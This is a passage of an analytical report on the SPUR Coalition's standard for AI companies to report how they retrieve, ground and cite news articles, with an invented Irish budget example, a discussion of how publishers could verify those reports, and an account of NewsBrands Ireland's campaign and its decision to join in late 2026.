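Publishers with ordinary contracts are in a better position because they can write the same requirement into an agreement that both sides sign, without using RSL. Reach, for instance, could ask for reports that meet SPUR's profile when its agreement with Amazon comes up for renewal. For now, contracts seem more likely than RSL to produce useful data, although they don't help the Irish publishers that have none.

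Sweeting (2026), in *Controlling the Machines*, compares SPUR's plan to the way Hollywood controlled the DVD. The studios controlled the licensing of the discs' encryption, so manufacturers had to sign an agreement before their players could show Hollywood films, and the studios used it to dictate what the players could do. News publishers have no equivalent control, because an AI system can read an open web page without SPUR's permission and without sending a report. The comparison would be closer if publishers put their articles behind effective barriers and admitted AI companies only if they had agreed to report, but publishers would still have to let in search engines and ordinary readers, which is much harder than encrypting a disc.

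### An example: a question about the budget

Suppose an Irish budget introduces a €600 tax credit for insulating a home. The credit and all the numbers that follow are invented. On budget night the Irish daily publishes an explainer, and at 8:15 a reader asks an AI assistant whether landlords can claim the credit. The operator's licence requires reports at the attribution level, with the intent level of privacy.

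The assistant fetches 12 pages, including the explainer, and loads three of them. It answers that landlords can claim the credit if they have registered the tenancy, names the newspaper as its main source and shows a box with the headline and a photograph. The reader clicks on the box. This produces six reports about the explainer:

| Time | Event | Who reports it | Invented details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
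| 20:15:02 | Retrieved | The newspaper's delivery network | Crawler's name; identifier 7F3 |
| 20:15:02 | Retrieved | The assistant | Identifier 7F3 |
| 20:15:04 | Grounded | The assistant | 900 tokens, not from a stored copy |
| 20:15:07 | Cited | The assistant | Paraphrase of 60 tokens; main source |
| 20:15:07 | Presented | The assistant | Headline and photograph |
| 20:15:40 | Engaged | The assistant | Click on a link |

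The two retrieval reports have the same identifier, so the newspaper counts them as one event, for a total of five events. It also learns the question's category, such as "tax", but does not see the question itself.

Over the next week many other people ask about the credit, and the assistant mostly uses a copy of the explainer that it has stored. The newspaper's totals for the explainer might look like this:

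| Event | Total for the week | Income at one cent per event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved from the newspaper's site | 400 | €4 |
| Grounded | 9,000, including 8,700 from stored copies | €90 |
| Cited | 3,600 | €36 |
| Presented | 2,700 | €27 |
| Engaged (clicks only) | 90 | €0.90 |

The newspaper's own log would have shown about 400 visits by the assistant, but more than 22 times as many sessions used the explainer. Only 300 of the groundings came from a fresh copy, so about 100 of the 400 fetches did not lead directly to an answer, which the log would not have shown either.

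The assistant cited the explainer in 40% of the sessions that used it and gave the newspaper no credit in the other 5,400. The newspaper could use this figure in its next negotiation to ask for a higher price for uncredited use, or for a promise that the assistant will cite its articles more often.

Clicks were 1% of groundings, so the newspaper would be unwise to accept a contract that offered traffic instead of money. Which event the newspaper charges for also matters far more than a small change in the rate. To earn €90 from retrievals, it would have to charge 22.5 cents for each one.

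The figures are more useful when the newspaper can compare them. If a second assistant grounded 2,000 sessions in the explainer and cited it in 1,600 of them, it would be using the explainer less than the first assistant but citing it at twice the rate. If political columns had only 50 groundings each while explainers had thousands, the newspaper would know which part of its archive to emphasise in a negotiation. These comparisons are possible only if every company means the same thing by "grounded" and "cited", which is the best argument for a common standard rather than a separate report from each AI company.

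Even if the assistant's reports are complete and accurate, the newspaper cannot work out how many readers it lost, because some of the 9,000 users would never have looked for its explainer and others might have read RTÉ's. It also doesn't know whether the answers were right about landlords. It sees only the events that concern its own content, so it cannot tell that the assistant used two other sources for the first answer. That makes it difficult to check an agreement like ProRata's, which divides revenue among all the publishers whose work went into an answer. The intermediary could solve this by reporting the number of other sources without naming them.

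A small newspaper may have nobody to study the figures. The draft lets it allow another organisation, such as an analytics company, to read its reports, and withdraw that permission at any time. NewsBrands Ireland could perhaps ask its members for the same permission and publish combined totals. It would need to keep each title's figures from the others, since they compete to sell their archives. Even a rough national total would give Irish publishers a figure they lack now for how often AI systems use Irish journalism.

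## October 2026 onwards: whether the reports can be checked and whether AI companies will send them

A licence can require an AI company to report each time it grounds an answer in a newspaper's article. But if the company pays per grounding, it saves money by reporting fewer of them, and the newspaper has no count of its own to compare with the company's. By early December 2026, SPUR did not appear to have published a method for checking the reports, and no large AI company appeared to have promised to send them.

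### What a newspaper can check

The main difficulty is checking grounding, which leaves no record outside the AI company's systems. Langer says retrieval is the only one of the standard's five events that has an independent observer. This is a little too pessimistic, because citations appear in answers anyone can ask for and clicks bring visitors to the newspaper's own site.

Suppose the Irish daily charges one cent per grounding, and an AI assistant uses its articles in 2 million sessions a year. The newspaper should receive €20,000. If the AI company reports 20% too few groundings, the newspaper receives €16,000 and can't detect the missing €4,000 from anything on its own server.

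The company could also omit reports by accident, if its software failed to send one whenever the assistant used a stored copy. In the budget example, 8,700 of the explainer's 9,000 groundings came from stored copies, so this fault would cut the week's income from €90 to €3. All 400 retrievals would still match the newspaper's log.

| Error in the company's reports | What the newspaper's log would show |
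| --- | --- |
| Some fetches are missing | The missing fetches, if the crawler identified itself |
| Groundings from stored copies are missing | Nothing |
| Groundings from fresh copies are missing | The fetches, but not whether the assistant used the articles |
| Clicks are missing | Visits from the assistant, if the reader's browser passes on where she came from |
| The assistant used another website's copy and reported nothing | Nothing |

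A newspaper can catch some omissions by asking the assistant questions. Suppose it asks 20 questions about old articles that few other people are reading, and each answer cites one of them. The newspaper should then receive 20 grounding reports at times it knows. If the company leaves out 20% of groundings at random, there is only about a 1% chance that all 20 reports arrive (0.8^20), so the newspaper would almost certainly notice. If the company leaves out only 1%, the newspaper has an 18% chance of noticing, but it loses only €200 a year.

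The test has a serious gap because it works best on answers that cite the newspaper. In the budget example, the assistant didn't credit the newspaper in 60% of the sessions that used the explainer. A company that left only those groundings out of its reports would pass every time. The newspaper could check answers that don't name it for facts that only it had published, but the assistant may have found those facts on a site that copied the story.

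### Auditors, intermediaries and SPUR's technical committee

Cryptographic signatures would not solve this. Langer explains that, according to the draft standard, a signature proves who sent a report but not that the report is true or that the company sent every report it should have.

Buttle told her that publishers should negotiate audit rights into their licences and that intermediaries between publishers and AI companies should do much of the checking. SPUR would only publish the standard. Langer concluded in July that until somebody verifies the figures, they are "directional intelligence, not invoice-grade truth". That seems right, because a newspaper could use unaudited figures to see which articles are popular, but it would be unwise to base its whole fee on them.

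An auditor could compare the reports with the company's internal records, which would expose a fault like the one with stored copies. The cost is a problem for small publishers. If an audit cost €30,000, the Irish daily would spend far more than the €4,000 it was losing, but fifty publishers sharing one auditor would pay €600 each. A licence could also make the AI company pay for the audit if it had under-reported by more than, say, 5%, as royalty contracts often do. Publishers without a licence would have no right to an audit.

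Buttle compares licensing to online advertising, where fraud was rampant until independent verification became routine. But advertisers can refuse to pay a website whose figures look wrong, whereas in AI licensing the company that pays also produces the figures. Royalties are a closer comparison, since authors and musicians have long depended on sales figures from the companies that owe them money. Audits have made that arrangement workable, though they haven't ended the disputes.

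The preview of the SPUR Coalition's profile sets requirements for how a company delivers its reports, but it does not require an independent check of the numbers. A "Compliant" grade from SPUR therefore does not yet mean that the numbers have been independently checked.

SPUR's first technical committee was to meet on 15 October to discuss "auditing and evidencing", including how publishers can assess what AI companies report, according to Abu-Fadel. There seems to be no public account of what it decided.

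### Which companies have agreed to take part

SPUR announced an AI Licensing Advisory Board alongside version 1.0 of the standard and invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, expected about 20 members and a first meeting in October. SPUR's announcement, quoted by Sweeting, also offers places to companies that run the technical infrastructure between publishers and AI systems. SPUR wants the businesses that will use the standards to help write them.

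Abu-Fadel reported that none of the five had confirmed by early October. There appears to be no public report since then that any of them has accepted or that the board has met. Membership would not commit a company to the standard.

Google said only that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to Digiday's questions. According to the Independent Media Association, SPUR told its members in August that it was in discussions with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The talks with OpenAI cannot have gone far into technical detail, because Springer said in October that the company was "aware of" the standard but had not commented on it. Microsoft has shown the most visible interest, by attending a London workshop on the draft.

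On 23 October, the European Publishers Council, a SPUR affiliate, asked the European Commission to stop Meta from introducing revised crawling terms. Meta had removed the word "train" from the terms, but the council argued that they still allowed training and AI-generated answers (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). SPUR's reports would settle only part of such a dispute, because they do not cover training.

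Three smaller companies, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, have told SPUR that they plan to build the standard into their products. The three sell licensing services or infrastructure to publishers and AI companies. Buttle says SPUR chose to begin with businesses that connect the two sides. This is a practical way to test the format, but only the AI companies can report grounding.

SPUR is also planning pilots and writing software to make reporting easier for AI agents. It says it is working with "industry partners" on proofs of concept, but Springer did not name the participants in any pilot. A pilot with a large AI company would be much better evidence of adoption than another publisher joining.

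### A company's reasons to report and not to report

Buttle argues on commercial grounds that an AI company that refuses to report will probably lose access to "the most valuable IP on the internet". This is true only if publishers can block such a company, which they often can't do at the moment.

Legal risk may give AI companies a stronger reason to send the reports. Sweeting points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest ever, and to the prominence of liability in the draft documents for its stock market listing. That settlement was about books from pirate libraries, so it is weak evidence of what a court would award for news articles. But a company with a licence and accurate reports could show that it had paid for what it used.

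A company without a licence has an incentive not to report, because telling the Irish daily that it had grounded 9,000 sessions in the explainer would give the newspaper a list of possible infringements. Voluntary reports will therefore probably come mostly from licensed companies, while Irish publishers have the least information about unlicensed ones.

AI companies can reasonably refuse to send users' questions to newspapers, but privacy is no reason to withhold a count. Click tokens are more troubling because, if a subscriber follows a link while logged in to the newspaper's site, the newspaper could connect her name with the pages the assistant retrieved for her. The tokens are optional, and an AI company has good reason to leave them switched off.

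An assistant that searched the web for 10 million questions a day, fetched 12 pages for each and loaded three of them would have to send 150 million retrieval and grounding reports a day. A large AI company already handles far more data than this. Any payments that followed would cost it much more than the reports, at a time when investors want a return on what it has spent.

Springer told Digiday that companies can get publishers' content quickly through scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, which offer free credits, while negotiating permission takes much longer. An AI company that uses such a service could still report groundings, since it can tell which page the text came from. But it has no licence requiring it to do so, and the newspaper's log shows at most a visit from the supplier's crawler.

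Publishers want governments to make this route harder. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that British news organisations backed a law against deceptive scraping in June, following a similar attempt in New York state. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the organisations' chief executives and editors asked the prime minister in October to support an AI transparency bill. If crawlers had to identify themselves truthfully, publishers could block them more reliably, and a licence would become more attractive. A law requiring SPUR's standard by name is less likely. Sweeting notes that attempts to mandate a particular technical standard have a poor record.

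### Other ways to count or control AI use

SPUR also competes with figures that AI companies choose to publish. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report on how often a site appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Website owners can see which pages appear most and in which countries, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) noted that the report still had no data on clicks or search queries. Without that data, the report can't settle the argument over how many visits AI Overviews take from newspapers.

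Microsoft's Bing counts how often AI answers cite a site. Practical Ecommerce's *Bing's Improved AI Performance Section* explains that the report covers the Copilot assistant, Bing's summaries and some partners, but does not name the partners or separate their figures. It also lists "grounding queries", the phrases the AI used to find the content it cited. These queries do not show a newspaper how often an assistant used its work without credit. OpenAI shares ChatGPT figures only with publishers that have licensed content to it, so Irish publishers without a licence get none.

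These tools are free, and Google's and Bing's already work, which SPUR cannot match. But for the budget explainer, a report like Google's would show something close to the 2,700 presentations and one like Bing's would show the 3,600 citations, while neither would show the 9,000 groundings. Google and Microsoft can also change what they count at any time.

IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, has created the Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP). Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab pitches plan to help publishers gain control* reports that it began by gathering publishers and companies that run delivery networks, with about a dozen publishers involved early on. CoMP mainly covers the terms of crawler access, while SPUR's standard covers what happens to the content afterwards, so a publisher could use both. MediaPost's *The New Deal* reports that CoMP supports payment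 models including pay-per-crawl and payment based on outcomes, and that IAB Tech Lab asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for input. Like SPUR, CoMP needs AI companies to use its standard as well as comment on it.

Libraries use COUNTER's rules to compare how often people read the journals and databases they pay for. COUNTER's preliminary guidance on AI counts content that an AI system incorporates into its final answer, but not content it only retrieved or considered, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (2026). This measure is closer to what a publisher would like to charge for than SPUR's grounding events, which include articles the model loaded but did not use. It is also harder to apply, because nobody can be sure which articles shaped an answer.

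Libraries can demand COUNTER usage reports before they buy a subscription, and a publisher that refuses may lose the sale. SPUR lacks this advantage because news publishers are the sellers, and many of the AI companies that might buy from them already have their articles.

**Charging or blocking crawlers.** Companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver web pages on behalf of publishers, can block crawlers before they reach the newspaper's server. Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests an article, Cloudflare replies with a price instead of the page. If the crawler's operator accepts the price and repeats the request, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money.

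This is the only system of these in which the publisher's side both counts the uses and enforces payment. But it counts fetches, and at one cent per fetch the explainer would earn €4 rather than €90. A crawler disguised as an ordinary browser may also get through, and a publisher still can't safely block Google's search crawler.

| System | What it measures | Who controls it | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
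| Google's report | Appearances in Google's AI features | Google | Website owners |
| Bing's report | Citations in Copilot, Bing and partner services | Microsoft | Website owners |
| CoMP | Mainly crawlers' access to content | IAB Tech Lab | Publishers and network companies helped to start it |
| COUNTER's AI guidance | Content incorporated into the final answer | COUNTER | Scholarly publishers and libraries |
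| Paid crawling | Fetches | The publisher and its delivery network | Publishers, and crawlers willing to pay |
| SPUR's standard | The five events | SPUR | Three intermediaries plan to |

Blocking and SPUR's standard would work best together. A newspaper could block AI crawlers by default and admit only companies whose licences required grounding reports. The block would give companies a reason to sign a licence, and the reports would provide counts of activity that the network can't detect.

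### Whether publishers can achieve more together

According to Digiday, SPUR is based on the idea that dozens of publishers coordinating on blocking, reporting and licensing might be able to make OpenAI or Google accept their terms, which no single publisher can do alone.

Publishers are substitutes for one another, which makes the argument stronger than it looks. If three of the four news sites that reported the €4 million shut out an AI assistant, it can still get the figure from the fourth. It loses access only if all four refuse. A coalition can therefore seem powerless for a long time, then gain power when the last important source joins.

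For the same reason, SPUR's size is a poor guide to its strength. An AI company that wants news from Ireland can ignore most of SPUR's members. Eight members that produced nearly all of one country's original reporting would have more power over AI answers about that country than 80 members spread around the world. SPUR is closest to this in Britain, where its members include the BBC, Sky News, ITV News and several national newspapers, though Reach was not a member in June.

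Publishers also need to be able to enforce a refusal. Buttle told Digiday that SPUR would publish a version of the results of its tests against scrapers. He also wants to call out businesses that depend on infringing copyright. Better defences would help more than bad publicity, since an obscure scraping company has little reputation to lose.

Publishers would then have to keep demanding SPUR's reports while AI companies offered some of them money to leave. Competition law makes it risky for SPUR to require this, but SPUR can recommend it, and each publisher can decide for itself to do it.

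Publishers also have a poor record of working together. Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, told Digiday that publishers failed to stop automated trading from turning their advertising space into a commodity, and that their own advertising alliances became one sales channel among dozens. He thinks SPUR is different because it focuses on permission rather than price, and because lawyers, editors and chief executives are running it instead of advertising staff. The focus on permission reduces the legal risk, but permission has value only if AI companies face consequences for using content without it.

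Publishers may need less bargaining power to get reports than to get a high price. A company that already wants a licence might agree to send counts if all its publishers asked for the same format, since one reporting system would be cheaper than fifty. This is SPUR's most realistic route to adoption, but it depends on large members such as the FT and The Guardian making the reports a condition of their next contracts, even if they have to accept a slightly lower fee.

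Regulators could also apply pressure that publishers cannot. On 8 July 2026 France's competition authority ordered Meta to resume negotiations in good faith and hand over data on remuneration within 15 days, after complaints from two publishers' organisations, Rijo reports. The interim order did not set a price, but it legally required the kind of information that SPUR is asking companies to provide voluntarily. If regulators ordered AI companies to disclose how often they used articles, the companies would need a format for the figures, and SPUR already has one.

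## September to November 2026: the Irish publishers' campaign and the decision to join

NewsBrands Ireland spent much of 2026 asking politicians for help with AI companies that its members could not get to negotiate on their own. In October it co-hosted a conference in Dublin, where the programme included a European commissioner and two Irish ministers. About six weeks later it joined the coalition. By then the Irish government had shown sympathy for publishers but did not appear to have proposed any law to help them.

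If the coalition is SPUR, 11 of the 17 titles on NewsBrands Ireland's list probably gained their first direct representative there. The other six already had an owner among SPUR's members. Publishers that want full membership presumably still have to join and pay for it themselves.

### The Dublin conference

NewsBrands Ireland announced the conference on 9 September, according to PRII's *NewsBrands Ireland to co-host Irish conference on copyright and human creativity* (2026). It co-hosted the event with the Irish Recorded Music Association (IRMA), which represents record companies, on 14 October at the Irish Film Institute. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment endorsed the conference.

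NewsBrands Ireland billed four main speakers: Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology; Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise; Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI; and Eleonora Rosati, the copyright scholar who opposes letting AI companies train without consent, even if they pay. Virkkunen was the most useful guest for publishers because she oversees EU copyright policy and the Commission's consultation on copyright was open until 3 November.

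Ann Marie Lenihan, chief executive of NewsBrands Ireland, said before the event that publishers had to keep control over how others access, license and copy their journalism and train AI systems on it. She called strong intellectual property rights "the foundation on which sustainable innovation depends". The Irish Times reported that its editor, Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, asked at the conference for a level playing field on which the media receive fair compensation for original work.

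Authors and film-makers also took part. The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *Copyright and Human Creativity in the age of AI conference* (2026) links to an interview at the conference in which Daniel McConnell, editor of the Business Post, questioned the director Neasa Hardiman and the historian Conor Kostick of the Irish Writers' Union.

IRMA wants legislators to enforce copyright fully, set clear rules for AI training, make developers more transparent and support a licensing market that pays creators fairly, according to Irish Tech News. Publishers ask for much the same, and politicians are probably more sympathetic to musicians than to newspaper owners. But a song's value is in its exact words and sound, while much of a news story's value is in its facts, which copyright does not protect. A law that stopped chatbots from reproducing lyrics would therefore do little for the newspaper that broke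 the modular homes story.

It is unclear what Burke and Smyth told the publishers, but they probably made no promises. NewsBrands Ireland's headline about the event was that news publishers and the music industry had called for "fair and robust AI legislation", and a trade body would normally put a minister's promise in the headline if it had one.

The Irish government also planned to host an International AI Summit at the Royal Dublin Society that day, 14 October, with Virkkunen also giving a keynote there, according to Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions*. Its theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". Her summit appearance may help explain how a small trade body got a commissioner onto its programme. The two events also let the government support creators at one venue and AI investment at the other without saying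 which would take priority if they conflicted.

### Ireland's EU presidency and its technology industry

Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, from 1 July to 31 December 2026. Hotpress explains that the presidency gives a government the power to negotiate and conclude EU legislation. That power was of little use on copyright because the Commission had not proposed any legislation to negotiate.

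A presidency can still decide what governments discuss, although it is supposed to be neutral when it chairs a negotiation. Denmark held the role in the second half of 2025 and used it to promote discussion of copyright and AI. It asked the other countries what they had learned from the press publishers' right and how to make licensing work for AI. It summarised the discussions in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Stocktaking Paper* (2025), whose foreword describes a growing inequality between copyright holders and the technology industry.

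NewsBrands Ireland hoped for something similar, describing the presidency as an opportunity to lead EU discussions on making AI policy support trusted media. It got an officially endorsed conference, but a conference cannot commit other governments to anything, and the presidency was due to end about five weeks after the news that NewsBrands Ireland had joined the coalition.

Ireland's other advantage is that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI run European business from Dublin. This makes it easier for an Irish publisher to sue them, because EU rules generally allow a claimant to sue a company in the country where the company is based. The Like Company case in Budapest, for example, is against Google's Irish subsidiary. A Dublin publisher could bring a similar claim in its local courts, though it would still need evidence and enough money for lawyers.

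The government is also cautious because large American technology companies employ many people in Ireland and pay a large share of its corporation tax. The Department of Enterprise is responsible for both copyright and the state agency that attracts foreign investors, so it has to weigh publishers' complaints against the interests of companies it wants to keep.

### The Irish government's position

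The government had already consulted publishers and online platforms about the press publishers' right in December 2023. The Department of Enterprise ran that consultation following a recommendation from the Future of Media Commission, an official inquiry into how to sustain Irish media. NewsBrands Ireland, the Irish Times Group, the Business Post and Mediahuis Ireland were among seven respondents on the publishers' side. Google Ireland and Technology Ireland, an industry lobby group, responded on the platforms' side. In its report, the department noted the difference in response rates and proposed that a review take the respondents' views into account.

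Publishers were still waiting for results in 2026. At the Oireachtas AI committee's hearing in February, Deirdre Veldon asked the government to help companies with "exercising our IP and our entitlement to compensation", The Irish Times reported. A representative of the National Union of Journalists wanted "clear and unambiguous enforcement of copyright law", so journalists and their employers agreed on this issue.

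NewsBrands Ireland (2026) was more specific at its annual briefing for politicians on 8 July. It asked the government to strengthen the way Ireland applies the EU Copyright Directive and to ensure that the AI Act protects copyright. The government could do the first alone by amending the 2021 regulations, but the second depends on the Commission and the other EU countries. The briefing also covered a court ruling on employment status, known as Karshan, which publishers feared would raise the cost of using freelance journalists.

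A week later the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, debated AI and copyright. Aengus Ó Snodaigh of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, had tabled a motion asking the government to use the presidency to "draw attention to and lead efforts to resolve" the problems, according to Complete Music Update (2026). He also wanted the government to consider legislation on licensing, transparency and fair pay, and to give the creative industries a place on its AI Advisory Council. The Dáil adopted the motion unanimously (Glynn, 2026, *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists*). Such a motion does not change the law or oblige the government to act.

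Smyth gave her clearest public answer in 2025. Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Dáil, raised the case of Kostick, who had found that Meta had used 52 of his works to train AI models without permission. Murphy asked whether such models should be allowed to operate outside normal copyright rules, and Smyth replied "No", according to The Conservative, a political website. Her answer commits the government to less than it seems to, because the text and data mining exception is part of copyright law and a company that relies on it can say that it operates within the rules.

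On 24 November 2026, three days before the news about NewsBrands Ireland, witnesses from the music industry told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad saw Ireland as a light-touch regulator of AI because it relied on technology companies. The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the committee intended to question the Department of Enterprise about this. James Geoghegan, of the governing party Fine Gael, called one witness's remarks "fairly charged".

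The witnesses had an interest in saying this, and a reputation abroad is weak evidence of what a government does. Ireland also can't weaken or strengthen the AI Act's copyright duties by itself, since the Commission enforces them. A better reason to doubt the government's commitment is that Ireland, unlike Italy and Belgium, never created the procedure NewsBrands Ireland had requested for bargaining with platforms.

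Until recently the government had a reasonable excuse for waiting, because technology companies were challenging both countries' laws in court. That excuse is weaker now that the EU's highest court has accepted the main features of the Italian model.

Once its EU presidency ends, Ireland can openly support or oppose the countries, led by Germany, that want the EU to make AI companies pay creators. Its choice from January 2027 on whether to join them will be better evidence of its position than anything ministers said in 2026.

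### The appeal to the EU–Canada summit

Twelve days after the Dublin conference, seven publishers' organisations appealed to the leaders of the EU and Canada, who were to meet in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. Four work at European level: the European Newspaper Publishers' Association, the European Magazine Media Association, the European Publishers Council and News Media Europe. The others were the French press alliance APIG, News Media Canada and Magazines Canada.

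Rijo reported that they wanted the summit's joint declaration to include a "firm commitment" to conditions that support free and sustainable media. They called AI summaries in search engines the most immediate challenge, and wanted publishers to be able to decide who uses their work, see how it is used and get paid. They also backed SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard.

This backing was less independent than it looks, because the European Publishers Council and News Media Canada were already SPUR affiliates. But it brought SPUR's work to governments' attention as a practical way to monitor AI use. If a government requires such monitoring, it will probably look first for a format the industry already supports.

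No Irish organisation signed the appeal under its own name, but NewsBrands Ireland took part indirectly through its membership of News Media Europe. Holding the presidency gave Ireland no special influence over the declaration, since the presidents of the European Council and the Commission normally represent the EU at these summits.

It is unclear whether the leaders included the pledge. Even as the publishers worded it, the pledge would have been a political statement that placed no duty on any company. The appeal did not name a technology company, give a figure for lost traffic or propose a legal text. These omissions may have made it easier for leaders to accept and to forget.

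APIG, one of the two organisations behind the French order against Meta in July, has had more success with regulators. On 11 August, 20 days after Google introduced AI Overviews in France, it also complained to France's competition authority about Google. NewsBrands Ireland could make a similar complaint to Ireland's competition authority in its own name, although the Commission's investigation into Google may already cover many of the same issues.

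### The decision to join

AdWorld reported on 27 November that NewsBrands Ireland had decided to join SPUR. In early November, NewsBrands Ireland's web page did not list SPUR among the organisations it belonged to, so it probably joined in the three weeks between, unless the page was out of date.

The coalition is much more likely to be SPUR than the other plausible candidate, the group of seven organisations behind the summit appeal. Those organisations are trade bodies concerned about AI, and Rijo describes them as a "transatlantic coalition". But "publisher rights" in AdWorld's headline is close to SPUR's full name, and SPUR had announced dozens of new members in October and was still growing in November. NewsBrands Ireland also had less reason to join the transatlantic group, because News Media Europe already represented it there.

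The terms do not appear to have been publicly confirmed. NewsBrands Ireland is presumably a fee-paying affiliate and probably got an offer like the one made to EANA, the news agencies' alliance, whose members can join SPUR at a discount. When EANA joined, David Buttle of SPUR called its agencies' journalism "profoundly valuable to those developing and deploying AI systems".

NewsBrands Ireland probably joined SPUR because the coalition offers a way to ask AI companies directly to disclose how they use journalism. For most of the year, NewsBrands had asked the government to require this disclosure, but legislation could take years. SPUR wants publishers to be able to "control and monitor" how AI systems use their content, which is close to what Lenihan asked for in the autumn. But Lenihan wanted control over training, which SPUR's standard does not record. The standard can help a publisher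 monitor the use of an article, but it does not give the publisher the power to stop that use.

Joining also let NewsBrands Ireland act without choosing between its members. It represents News Corporation, which has large licences with OpenAI and Meta, as well as titles with no licence. All of them can support a demand for better information, whereas a campaign for one kind of payment could divide them.

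Membership also doesn't require NewsBrands Ireland to break with the technology companies. According to headlines on the NewsBrands Ireland website, the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism, sponsored the 2026 Irish Journalism Awards, and a Microsoft education programme worked with NewsBrands Ireland's scheme for young journalists. These arrangements don't make its criticism insincere, but an organisation with such ties might find it more comfortable to press these companies as one of more than 80 members than on its own.

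Neither AI companies nor Irish ministers appear to have reacted publicly by early December. The companies had little reason to respond, since NewsBrands Ireland has no articles to license or withhold.

### What changes for each publisher

The effect on a publisher depends mostly on whether its owner was already in SPUR. The table counts the titles on NewsBrands Ireland's list and assumes that the coalition is SPUR:

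| Publisher | Titles on the list | Earlier link to SPUR through its owner | Effect of NewsBrands Ireland's membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMGT | 5 | Seat on the board since November | Very little |
| Business Post | 1 | Bonnier News, a member since June | A second, Irish representative |
| Reach | 5 | None in June | Probably its first direct representation |
| News Corporation | 3 | None known | Probably its first direct representation |
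| Irish Times Group | 2 | None known | Probably its first direct representation |
| Irish Farmers Journal | 1 | None known | Probably its first direct representation |
| Mediahuis Ireland | 0 | Founding member with a seat on the board | None |

The 11 titles without a known link belong to four publishers. Two of these, Reach and News Corporation, are large international companies that could easily join SPUR themselves. Either may have done so since the summer. The membership therefore matters most to the Irish Times Group and the Irish Farmers Journal, which have three titles between them.

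DMGT and Mediahuis can both raise Irish concerns on SPUR's board, where an affiliate probably has no seat, but it is less certain that they will. Irish titles are a small part of the business of DMGT, which Owen describes as the owner of the Daily Mail. Mediahuis has more at stake in Ireland. It has more than 30 news brands in six markets, according to Press Gazette, and bought the Irish Independent's publisher in 2019 in a deal worth €145.6 million. In the announcement that Mediahuis had joined, SPUR promised to look for ways to make licensing easier and to identify gaps in the tools that protect publishers' content. Both would benefit Irish titles, as they would other publishers' titles.

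**The Business Post.** Journalism UK's *30 new publishers join SPUR Coalition, in global expansion for AI standards* names the Swedish group Bonnier News among the members announced on 3 June. About two weeks later, AdWorld's *Bonnier News Takes Control of Business Post Group* (2026) reported the change of ownership. SPUR does not seem to have published a rule on whether a group's membership covers newspapers it acquires later. If membership does cover them, the Business Post may already be entitled to SPUR's shared resources without paying a separate fee, so it should ask Bonnier before paying for anything.

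Around the time of SPUR's launch, Reach wanted to know how much work membership would involve, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training courses. NewsBrands Ireland's affiliation lets Reach's Irish editors follow the discussions with little work in the meantime, but it may not cover all of Reach's Irish sites. Reach also owns DublinLive, and the Irish Times Group owns BreakingNews.ie, according to Dublin Inquirer's *AI is not just coming to newsrooms in Ireland, it's already here*. Neither site is on NewsBrands Ireland's list.

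Reach and News Corporation will probably decide about full membership in London or New York, based on their whole business. That leaves a good part of the Irish newspaper market outside Irish control. UK-based newspapers, including DMGT's titles, made up 25% of weekday print sales and 33% of Sunday print sales, according to 2023 figures cited by media-ownership.eu.

The Irish Times Group has been at the centre of the campaign. Veldon is vice-chair of NewsBrands Ireland, Mac Cormaic spoke at the conference, and the group's chief financial officer took part in the July briefing. The group also has the strongest reason of any NewsBrands Ireland member to join SPUR separately, because it has a large archive, many paying subscribers and no parent company to join for it. As a standard member, it could take part directly in the technical work and would probably get SPUR's report on defences against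 scrapers. NewsBrands Ireland may also receive the report, but it might not be free to pass it on.

The Irish Farmers Journal, a specialist weekly, would get less for a membership fee set for large publishers, so associate membership may suit it better. Its bargaining position may be stronger than its size suggests. Few publications cover Irish cattle prices in detail, so AI companies would find its reporting harder to replace than budget coverage, which many newspapers provide. Reports of how often AI systems use its articles to answer questions could show whether people ask about the subjects it covers.

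Local newspapers mostly remain outside these arrangements. They have their own trade body, Local Ireland, and NewsBrands Ireland's membership does not cover them. The managing editor of The Anglo-Celt, a Cavan newspaper, spoke at the July briefing, but her paper is not on the list. Papers like hers are often the only ones that report on their county council. To be covered, they would have to ask Local Ireland to join SPUR or pay for membership themselves.

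In a sense, every Irish title on the list had already been represented in SPUR for months. NewsBrands Ireland belonged to WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, which joined SPUR in June, according to Newsworks, a British newspaper marketing body that joined at the same time. Nothing suggests that this indirect representation helped the Irish titles. NewsBrands Ireland now represents them in SPUR directly, but they will benefit only if it uses its membership to ask for something.

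NewsBrands Ireland could begin with the "Compliant" grade, which a company can earn under the June preview of SPUR's profile without reporting any groundings. It could ask SPUR to require grounding reports for the grade without publishers having to agree on a price. If SPUR agreed, publishers with licences could check their payments better, and those without would have a clearer standard to ask for in their first contract.
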